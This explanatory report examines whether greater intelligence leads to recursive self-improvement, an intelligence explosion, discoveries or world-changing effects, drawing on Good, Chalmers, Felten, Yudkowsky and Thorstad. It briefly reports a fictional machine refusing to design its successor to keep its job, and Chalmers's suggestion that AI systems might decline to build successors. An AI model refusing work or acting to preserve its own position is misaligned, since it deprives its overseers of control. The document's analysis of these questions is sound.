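# Does greater intelligence necessarily bring self-improvement, new discoveries or transformative effects?

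## The claim and the terms it depends on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, and progress keeps accelerating. It is the best known of several effects that people expect from machines that think better than humans. Many also expect such machines to discover what humans have overlooked, and to change the economy, science or the balance of power as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Hopeful and catastrophic forecasts about advanced AI often rely on all three effects. Researchers disagree about whether greater intelligence brings them, and about how sure anyone can be.

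The classic argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

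Good's "unquestionably" is stronger than his definition supports. The definition guarantees that the machine beats every human engineer at designing machines, but not that it can design something better than itself, that anyone builds the design, or that the next improvement is as large as the last. Good did consider one way the process could stall, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

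The paper's conclusions are more cautious than its famous passage. In the conclusions, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that an explosion would follow. The century ended without such a machine, which counts against his dates but neither supports nor weakens the conditional claim that if one existed, an explosion would follow.

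### Three conclusions, not one

People conclude that greater intelligence improves itself, finds what nobody has considered, and transforms the world. Any one of these conclusions can hold while the other two fail. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) similarly divides the outlook of many people who work on AI into recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation. He points out that each part combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale.

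Self-improvement can happen without new discoveries and with little effect on the outside world. For example, a coding system could apply published speed-ups to its own training software. Its successor would train faster and apply more of them, and after a few rounds none would be left.

Discovery can also occur without self-improvement or transformative effects, and mathematics gives the clearest examples. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have since verified it. Such a proof, whatever its value to mathematicians, does not change the model that helped find it and has no immediate effect on industry.

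The steam engine had transformative effects with no intelligence at all. Good himself gave an example of machines that could have such effects without greater intelligence, self-improvement or new discoveries. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he admitted that his expectations might be wrong and that people might have to settle for machines with "a modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory. He thought that even these would almost certainly transform scientific research and trade, although most of their work would look uninspired beside that of gifted humans.

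A system that kept improving itself would presumably be more likely to make discoveries, and enough discoveries could transform an economy. But each of these steps needs its own evidence. Rapid self-improvement in a laboratory, for example, does not show how fast medicine or manufacturing will change.

### Intelligence, capability and power

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things, especially the word "intelligence". The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that even people who agree that intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. The working definition most widely used among AI theorists comes from *Universal Intelligence*, in which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent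 here is anything that takes in information and acts on it. Legg and Hutter collected and examined more than 70 earlier definitions while developing theirs, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026).

Their model behind these words is simple. The agent chooses actions, and the environment sends back observations together with a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. An intelligent agent collects a lot of reward in many different environments, including ones it has never met. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. A dull player does not. (With fair coins,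 on the other hand, the cleverest player imaginable still wins only half the time.)

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of reasoning, planning and learning. They also distinguish it from knowledge, which counts only if the agent can use it, and from persistence, since an agent that tries a vast number of solutions may eventually find the right one without much intelligence. In this report, intelligence means the ability to reach goals across many kinds of problem by reasoning, learning and planning. The definition includes these methods because an agent can also reach its goals through wealth or sole control of a laboratory.

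Capability is narrower than intelligence. It is what a system can do on a given kind of task with given tools, data and time. Power is the ability to change the world as one wants, and it depends on resources, position and what others do, as well as on thinking.

A brilliant chemist without a laboratory learns new fields quickly, spots flaws in other people's reasoning and plans ten steps ahead. She can predict on paper which of two reactions is more likely to work, but she can't make any compounds or measure how toxic they are. If someone gives her a laboratory, her capability at making compounds rises at once, although she is no more intelligent than before.

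Suppose she then makes a drug that works in a dish. She still needs money for trials, patients who volunteer, a regulator's approval and a company willing to manufacture it. Getting these takes power, and the mediocre heir to a pharmaceutical firm may have much more of it than she does. She can use her intelligence to gain some power, for instance by persuading the heir, but how much she gains also depends on the heir.

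Some writers define intelligence in a way that already includes power. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on the safety of general-purpose AI, adopts the Legg and Hutter definition and concludes that the more intelligent an agent is, the more control it will have over whatever is relevant to its goals. It adds that if two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically win. This is partly right, but the definition concerns performance across a wide range of environments, whereas a conflict takes place in one of them, where the parties may start with very unequal means. The chemist would outdo the heir over a wide range of problems and might still lose to him in court. Writers who include power in the definition therefore assume, without showing it, that an agent with better average performance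 also has the stronger position in a particular conflict.

### Self-improvement, explosion, discovery, transformation

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps make better AI again. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. RSI does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a distributed arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Because of that last condition, showing that an AI helps researchers write code is not enough to demonstrate a sustained loop.

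Others use the term more narrowly. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defined it in September 2026 as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). RSI is already under way by Amodei's definition but has not yet begun by the newspaper's, so two people can agree on every fact about the laboratories and still disagree about whether RSI has started.

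An intelligence explosion is RSI in which progress keeps accelerating instead of fading or staying steady. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes RSI as the mechanism and the explosion as the process it may drive. If AI assistance doubles the speed of research once and the speed then stays at the new level, the laboratory has RSI but no explosion. The acceleration would have to last long enough to matter, but it need not go on forever. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinite capability, even when a mathematical model predicts it.

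A discovery is a true or working result that nobody had before. Finding a known result again does not count, even if it shows great skill, and neither does an idea that is merely new. A chemist can draw a hundred new molecules, most of which will be useless. She has discovered a drug only when somebody makes one of them and it works. Good's 1962 essay gave discovery a larger place than the later paper did. It described an explosion in science, and by "explosive" Good meant far faster than science had ever moved. An associate editor of the book, which Good edited, added a dissenting note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway.

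A transformative effect is a change in the economy, in science or in who holds power on the scale of the industrial revolution, or a catastrophe on that scale. The term covers both good and bad effects. I. J. Good proposed valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, which one estimate put at at least 100 billion pounds. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

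### Must, probably will, could

Each of the three conclusions can be stated as something that greater intelligence *must*, *probably will* or *could* bring about. *Must* allows no exceptions, so a single condition that might fail is enough to refute the claim. *Probably will* means that the effect is more likely than not, which requires an estimate and evidence for it. *Could* may mean that someone can describe a mechanism and thinks it has a real chance of working, or only that nothing we know rules the effect out. Philosophers call this second sense epistemic possibility, and it does not indicate how likely the effect is.

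Few defenders of the idea now claim strict necessity, and some of the earliest did not either. In a 1951 lecture quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Turing said only that "it seems probable" that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from an institute devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, said that an intelligence explosion "may" follow human-level AI. The economics paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats such an explosion as conditional on, among other things, AI improving itself faster than new ideas become harder to find.

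In the economic model of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, software alone drives an explosion in 49% of simulations, an outcome he calls "plausible but uncertain". Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who thinks a rapid explosion would most likely kill everyone, allows in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit some obstacle. Very few people today therefore hold the view that a proof against inevitability would refute.

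That proof also does little to weaken an argument about catastrophic risk, which doesn't require the outcome to be necessary or even probable. The probability only has to be high enough, given the size of the loss, to justify precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and removes a 2% chance of losing $1,000. The expected saving is $20, so the precaution is worth taking even though the loss would almost certainly not have happened. Williams reasons in roughly this way. He leans towards the sceptics but finds no conclusive argument for their view, and concludes that the chance they are wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

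But mere possibility is not enough for this purpose. Calculating an expected loss requires a probability, and countless other disasters are equally "not ruled out". Because nobody knows what a greater intelligence could do, we can't rule out that it will do something incredible, but people often conclude without further evidence that it probably will.

Chains of steps need the same care, because a chain can be improbable even when each step is probable. Suppose one route to a catastrophe requires self-improvement, then a dangerous discovery, then the power to use it. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 34%. At 10% per step, it falls to one in a thousand. These figures are illustrative, and other routes to the same catastrophe would add to its overall probability. A one-in-three risk would be appalling, and a one-in-a-thousand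 risk may still justify considerable spending, but they call for different policies.

A plan that counts on benefits has to meet a higher standard of likelihood than a warning does. If a government puts off dealing with a costly problem because it expects smarter machines to solve it, that outcome needs to be at least probable, since the government will be worse off if the machines don't solve it.

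By late 2026 the question had become practical. Anthropic says that Claude increasingly helps to develop its own successors, and the research nonprofit METR published an outside assessment in November that supports the company's account of a speed-up. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yet in September Amodei had urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and US President Donald Trump opposed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, ETV Bharat reports. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers,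 such as coding, carries over to the other abilities that self-improvement would need. If he is right, one of the main arguments for slowing down no longer holds.

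## How much more intelligence achieves

A system that thinks better than people may do a task slightly better, vastly better or no better. Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent achieves on a task when its intelligence rises and everything else, including its tools, money and time, stays fixed. Achievement plotted against intelligence forms a curve, and its shape differs for each task.

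In Legg and Hutter's game with two fair coins, more intelligence doesn't help once a player has worked out that one head is the best guess. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, a player who keeps guessing one head wins 32% of the rounds, while one who notices the bias and guesses two heads wins 64%. No player can do better than that, so more intelligence again stops helping. On a hard theorem, more intelligence achieves little until it is enough to find a proof. Mathematicians who fall just short may have little to show for their work, while a slightly more able colleague gets the whole result.

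In a 2018 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, the computer scientist Ed Felten sketched how the value of an AI system's work on a single task changes with its performance. In his model, improvements add value within one range of performance and hardly any below or above it. Felten expected improvements to add somewhat more value in reality than in the model, because a better solution to one task may help with others, and people may use more of something once it improves.

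### One quantity or many

Drawing such a curve assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter from Stellenbosch University for the Springer collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, disputes this. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different mental abilities, and each animal's abilities serve it well enough where it lives. The chapter concludes that minds differ along many dimensions, and that more of everything isn't always better. An extra ability can harm an animal if it uses too much energy or brings in more information than the animal can process in time. On this view, anyone predicting a superintelligent machine still has to say what it will excel at, since fluent language, for instance, does not guarantee social skill or scientific creativity.

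The usual reply is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, from reaction time to general knowledge. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, and IQ tests estimate it. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AI models that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of test problems, likewise tend to do well on the rest. This allows the research group Epoch AI to combine about 50 benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index.

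In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a reason to expect such a pattern. It observes that a larger working memory and faster thinking help with almost every demanding mental task. Humans also build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines with brains that evolved to solve quite different problems, so some of what makes humans good at this must be general.

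However, these correlations hold among minds of a similar kind. The forum essay attributes them to the similarity of human brains to one another, and of language models to one another. If people took the AI benchmarks, or the models took IQ tests, the pattern would be much weaker. The essay gives the example of a bat scientist, who would rate human vision as excellent and human biosonar as very poor. So *g* is a fair reason to expect that a person who is excellent at mathematics is also good with words, but a much weaker reason to expect that a machine that surpasses all mathematicians will also surpass all negotiators.

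Defenders of the single scale can avoid part of this problem. A machine that outperformed every human at every mental task would be more intelligent than any human, however one weighted the abilities. But this would not show how much more intelligent it was. If the machine were better at some tasks and worse at others, even the ranking would depend on how much each ability counts.

### Chess and the choice of scale

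Chess has unusually good data on what improvement requires, because players have an agreed measure of skill and the records go back decades. In an early 2018 article for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Over more than thirty years, computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially, but the ratings rose in nearly a straight line, by about 50 points a year.

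The ratings are on the Elo scale. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win.

| Elo gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Ratio of the two players' expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measures how skill at chess and Go rises with computing power. Between 1957 and 2019, the computing power used by chess programs grew by a factor of 100 million. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 80% against an opponent at the old level. For Go, the gain was 246 points.

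The way chess programs work explains much of this. A program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and judges the positions they lead to. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, each extra move of foresight multiplies the work by ten, so looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means examining a million. Thompson and his co-authors found a similar pattern in more practical fields. Ten times the computing power went with three-day weather predictions that were a third of a degree more accurate, and with predicted protein structures that scored 6.7 points higher out of 100.

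Computing power and algorithms improved over the same years, so their contributions are hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess performance. But they also cite an estimate that a modern chess algorithm running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him. A designer who found that algorithm in 1994 would have gained hundreds of rating points without buying new hardware.

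Felten used chess to question Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He suggested that designing machines may be like playing chess, with exponential increases in a designer's intelligence bringing only linear increases in how well it designs. Machine intelligence would then grow only slightly faster than linearly. Felten finds this very plausible but says that nobody can know for sure. The chess record can't settle the question because it shows how much skill people got from faster computers and better algorithms, not how much a more intelligent designer would achieve. Felten connects the two by analogy.

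Some readers also objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that exponentiating every Elo rating gives a second scale, which he called ExpElo. ExpElo compares players by the ratio of their ratings instead of the difference and predicts exactly the same results, but progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in ExpElo.

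Whether returns to computing power appear to diminish depends on the scale used to measure players' skill. On the Elo scale, every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same 242 points, so each further point takes more computing power than the last. If strength is instead defined as 10 raised to the power of rating/400, a player with twice another's strength has twice the expected score when they play each other. A tenfold increase in computing power then multiplies strength by about four, so returns still diminish, but far more gently. If we square strength and call the result "mastery", the same increase multiplies mastery by about 16, and returns are increasing. All three scales rank the players in the same order and describe the same game results.

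Felten defended Elo as the natural scale, pointing out that the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. One commenter, Sami Liedes, replied that results only rank players, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess but said that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a system misidentifies. That error rate has a clear meaning, but it may not measure what people care about. Cutting it from 2% to 1% may matter little in an app that sorts holiday photos and a great deal in one that looks for tumours.

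Measures of AI progress have the same problem. Epoch's index has risen in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on differently stretched scales. If the time horizon measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to its successor Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all previous AI progress. The essay calls this implausible and concludes that existing measures can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better.

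So "returns to intelligence are diminishing" means little until someone names the unit. The best units are things that people want for their own sake, such as patients cured or hours saved. In chess, a player might simply want to beat one particular rival. Starting level with him, she gains 26 percentage points of expected score from her first 200 Elo points, 15 from the next 200 and only 8 from the 400 after that. Her returns diminish whichever scale the chess federation uses. (They also end eventually, because nobody can play better than perfectly.)

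### From chimpanzees to humans

Human evolution seems to suggest much steeper returns to intelligence. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have no cumulative technology. If a modest difference in brains produced such a large difference in achievement, a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans might surpass them by as much as they surpass chimpanzees.

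Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a more careful version as part of a larger case for self-improvement. Yudkowsky thinks brain size explains little by itself. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, since organ size can change quickly. He infers that most of the difference lies in how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms.

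Yudkowsky's first piece of evidence is the pace of evolution. If each equal step in intelligence required ten times as much effort as the one before, each improvement in the brains of human ancestors should have taken far longer than the last. He sees no sign of this in the fossil record. Modern humans also didn't need brains a hundred times larger than those of *Australopithecus*. He takes this as evidence against models in which steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware, as steady gains in Elo seem to.

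Yudkowsky's second argument concerns the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favor using less energy, and brains would shrink. The brains of human ancestors grew instead, even as their algorithms improved. He concludes that additional thinking must have continued to improve survival and reproduction enough to outweigh the energy it used.

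Yudkowsky acknowledges that this argument gives no numbers. It rules out sharply diminishing returns over a certain period in the past, but it doesn't show how steep the curve was or whether it stays steep above the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, and he infers from this that there has been no strong recent pressure for larger brains as such. The problem with scales also applies here, because saying that evolution improved intelligence at a steady pace requires a unit of intelligence that works for both *Australopithecus* and modern humans. He admits that the pace is hard to quantify.

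Another objection is that the comparison attributes the achievements of culture to the brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success mainly to knowledge that groups build up over generations. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. He points out that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have a symbolic language in which they can state and teach complex ideas, and that they improve on the inventions of earlier generations. In both cases humans went from having nothing to having something, and Vinding thinks nobody can repeat that step, since a machine can refine physics, for example, but can't create it for the first time.

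Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn science as people today, yet for most of human history people had neither science nor advanced machines. What they could achieve changed enormously over thousands of years without a comparable change in their brains, so the human brain was not enough by itself. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power stations no more efficient than the day before. People might then improve the machines more quickly, but many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only once or twice more.

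Vinding's argument is also weak where it describes further progress in knowledge and technology as "merely quantitative", because a quantitative change can be very large. The industrial revolution was quantitative in this sense, since people already had language, tools and inventions to build on, yet it transformed the world. Later progress can do the same even if nobody can repeat the first step.

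Yudkowsky anticipated much of this dispute and argued both sides. He writes that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain. Individual intelligence and culture therefore had to work together, and one can't simply divide the credit between them. But he also argues that if learning from one another was a threshold that humans have already crossed, a smarter species can't get the same gain from crossing it again.

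But humans may be only just past that threshold. They pass on knowledge slowly, through speech, writing and years of schooling, and lose much of it. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who can transfer whole skills to one another. He also raises an objection, that going from no shared knowledge to a little might have mattered more than going from a little to nearly all of it. The printing press is evidence against this objection, because it seems to have brought great gains by improving sharing, even though people had already been speaking and writing for thousands of years.

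AI systems could in principle share knowledge in the way Yudkowsky imagines. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had argued that a lone genius can't do much. In reply, MIRI describes a server farm as a large group of Einsteins, one for each computer. When one learns something, the others can have it almost at once, and adding another Einstein only requires copying a file. They would also start with everything humanity has already written down.

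MIRI illustrates the scale with medicine. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has seen 100,000 patients. Britain's National Health Service sees about as many in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from a year of the service's records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of a doctor's experience.

The cultural objection therefore leaves open the possibility that AI could achieve a great deal. If accumulated knowledge multiplies what a mind can achieve, a machine that shares knowledge better than people do might benefit more from it. But the objection does weaken the analogy with chimpanzees. The ancestors of humans had almost no competitors with accumulated knowledge, whereas an AI system would face billions of people who already have science, machines and institutions. Thousands of copies of an artificial Einstein, all trained on the same material, might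 also make the same mistakes and so achieve less than an equal number of different scientists. The human case shows that a change in minds can have enormous consequences when the conditions are right. But brains, language and culture changed together in that single case, so we can't use it to estimate how much a further change would bring.

### Exceptional people

Differences among humans offer some evidence of what more intelligence achieves, because researchers can compare many people and follow them for decades. Higher IQ predicts better academic achievement, better job performance and a lower rate of accidental death, though far from perfectly.

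In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began a long-term study of about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had IQs of 135 or more. Many of them had successful professional careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley, whom Terman's team had tested but not selected, won one in physics.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, included people further above the average. In *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013), Kell, Lubinski and Benbow reported on 320 participants who had scored in the top one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. Of these, 44% had doctorates by age 38, compared with about 2% of American adults.

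These results show that high ability in childhood goes with high achievement later, and the gap in doctorates is large. They don't show how much of that achievement is due to ability. Able children also tend to get more encouragement and better schooling, and universities award doctorates partly for the same skills the tests measure. Terman's results also show that a high score is a poor way to identify the few people who make the greatest discoveries.

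Yudkowsky uses the example of the mathematician John von Neumann to argue that people can differ greatly in what they achieve without differing much in brain size. Many of von Neumann's brilliant colleagues considered him the cleverest of them all. He produced far more than twice as much science as the average person of his time, apparently without a brain twice the normal size. Among people in general, brain size has a correlation of about 0.3 with IQ, and childhood nutrition and disease could account for some of that. A brain 25% larger than average doesn't automatically make someone superintelligent, because some people already have brains that large.

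These studies provide little evidence about minds that differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another. All people have brains with the same basic structure and neurons of about the same speed, and nobody can make a copy of themselves or work on a problem for a thousand years. The studies therefore cover only a small range of possible intelligence. Outside that range, achievement could rise steeply with intelligence in some places and barely rise in others.

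The IQ scale does not help extend the curve, because it gives a person's rank among other people. The average is 100, and each 15 points is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, and no human population is large enough to include someone of that rank. Someone who predicts what a machine with an IQ of 1,000 could do has therefore not specified how intelligent it is.

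Differences in rewards can also exaggerate differences in ability. The best footballers earn many times more than ordinary professionals without being many times faster or stronger, because football rewards winners so heavily that a small advantage in skill can bring a very large advantage in pay. The same may be true of scientists, since the first to make a discovery usually gets most of the credit, even if a rival was only a month behind. Without the winner, the discovery would have come a month later. A mind that could find what no rival was close to finding would contribute far more, but we can't distinguish the two cases by comparing prizes and salaries.

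## The argument for self-improvement, premise by premise

Good needed only two sentences to get from a machine that outthinks everyone to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt this reasoning as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

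1. People will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. AI++ will therefore exist one day.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He adds "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. The conclusion is therefore conditional, and a ban on the research would not refute it.

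Chalmers gives two reasons for premise 1. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the second reason. Evolution may produce intelligence only by extraordinary luck, and we would still see a success on our own planet, because there is nobody to observe the failures. As a result, Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries.

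Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Making a brain simulation more accurate also stops helping once it matches the original brain. But engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and today's AI systems come from machine learning. To reject premise 2, someone would have to hold that intelligence peaks at about the human level, or that human designers can reach that level but go no further. Both are possible, but nobody has given a good reason to expect either.

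### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose people build AI₁, which is more intelligent than they are by some margin. AI₁ then designs AI₂, which exceeds AI₁ by at least the same margin, and so on until the series reaches AI++. The series continues only if each system can design something significantly better than anything its creator could have designed. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

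How far self-improvement goes depends on whether the gains hold steady or shrink with each generation. If every system is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. If the gain is 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time, no successor is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original. Both series begin with the same step, so we can't tell which one we are in from seeing one AI system build a better one.

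Chalmers concedes that the outcome also depends on how one measures intelligence. If the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on a transformed version of that scale, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that agree reasonably well with ordinary judgments of intelligence, though these leave a good deal of room for different scales, as they do with chess ratings. He also makes the thesis easier to defend by requiring it to hold only for one family of designs, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

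A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Those activities include training teachers, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects that. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains can absorb only so much. Someone who accepts Good's argument needs to explain why designing AI differs from teaching. One answer is that a designer can change the learner's brain, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. That removes one limit, but it doesn't show that more intelligent designers would produce proportionally more intelligent AI.

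Chalmers groups the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles would prevent any ability from amplifying itself for long. Intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink as in the halving series. A correlation obstacle would mean that one ability amplified itself but improved few others, so that systems became ever better at programming but remained poor at science or at making peace. A manifestation obstacle would prevent people or systems from using an ability they had. A war might destroy the laboratories, energy might run out, a government might forbid the work, or the systems themselves might decline to make successors. Chalmers thinks that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but that a lack of motivation is the obstacle most likely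 to prevent an explosion.

### Skill at designing AI

Good's definition guaranteed skill at designing machines, but Chalmers's AI+ only has to be more intelligent overall. It could be better than any human at law, languages and physics and still be a mediocre designer of AI.

Chalmers has an answer that doesn't rely on general intelligence. He considers any ability G for which a gain brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. He assumes that people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and that a second ability we care about, H, rises whenever G rises far enough. If nothing interferes, G explodes and H explodes with it. Chalmers's example of G is programming, and H could be some kind of reasoning. H doesn't have to rise in the designers themselves. For example, being good at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it might help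 the system create happy ones.

This version is easier to test because programming is easier to measure than intelligence. But building a better AI system takes more than programming. Somebody also has to decide which experiments are worth running, notice when a result is too good to be true, and judge what "better" should mean. If progress in coding doesn't carry over to those skills, as Salvaggio suspects, better programming will lead to further improvement only until those skills become the limit. The process could also start earlier than Good imagined. Chalmers points out that a system far below human level overall could begin it if it were good enough at improving itself.

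His evidence for proportionality is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have led to a large difference in what they designed, a computer in Turing's case and nothing important in the other. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections. First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made, so it is no evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. Second, it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it's doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything.

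Both objections succeed. Chalmers could answer that he offered the example only as a hint, and in his later reply he admits that he has no conclusive argument. He also expresses mild disappointment that none of the 26 commentaries examined the proportionality thesis, since he thinks the prospects for a full explosion may largely depend on it.

### Whether the gain repeats

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the growth that an explosion requires. The one that most directly challenges the proportionality thesis is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish swim near the surface and bite at anything, but later ones live deeper and are more wary. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014,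 the computer industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell by a factor of 18.

Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't make discoveries easier to find, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in who works on it. He is right, but the transistor record also shows that progress can stay fast while research productivity falls, provided enough extra research goes in. In a self-improvement loop, each improvement adds to the research that produces the next one, so falling productivity would slow the loop drastically only if it fell faster than the supply of research grew. Thorstad notes that many models of an explosion already include falling productivity. His evidence rules out sustained fast progress without growing research effort, but it can't show whether that effort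 would grow quickly enough. He also allows that diminishing productivity may do little to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

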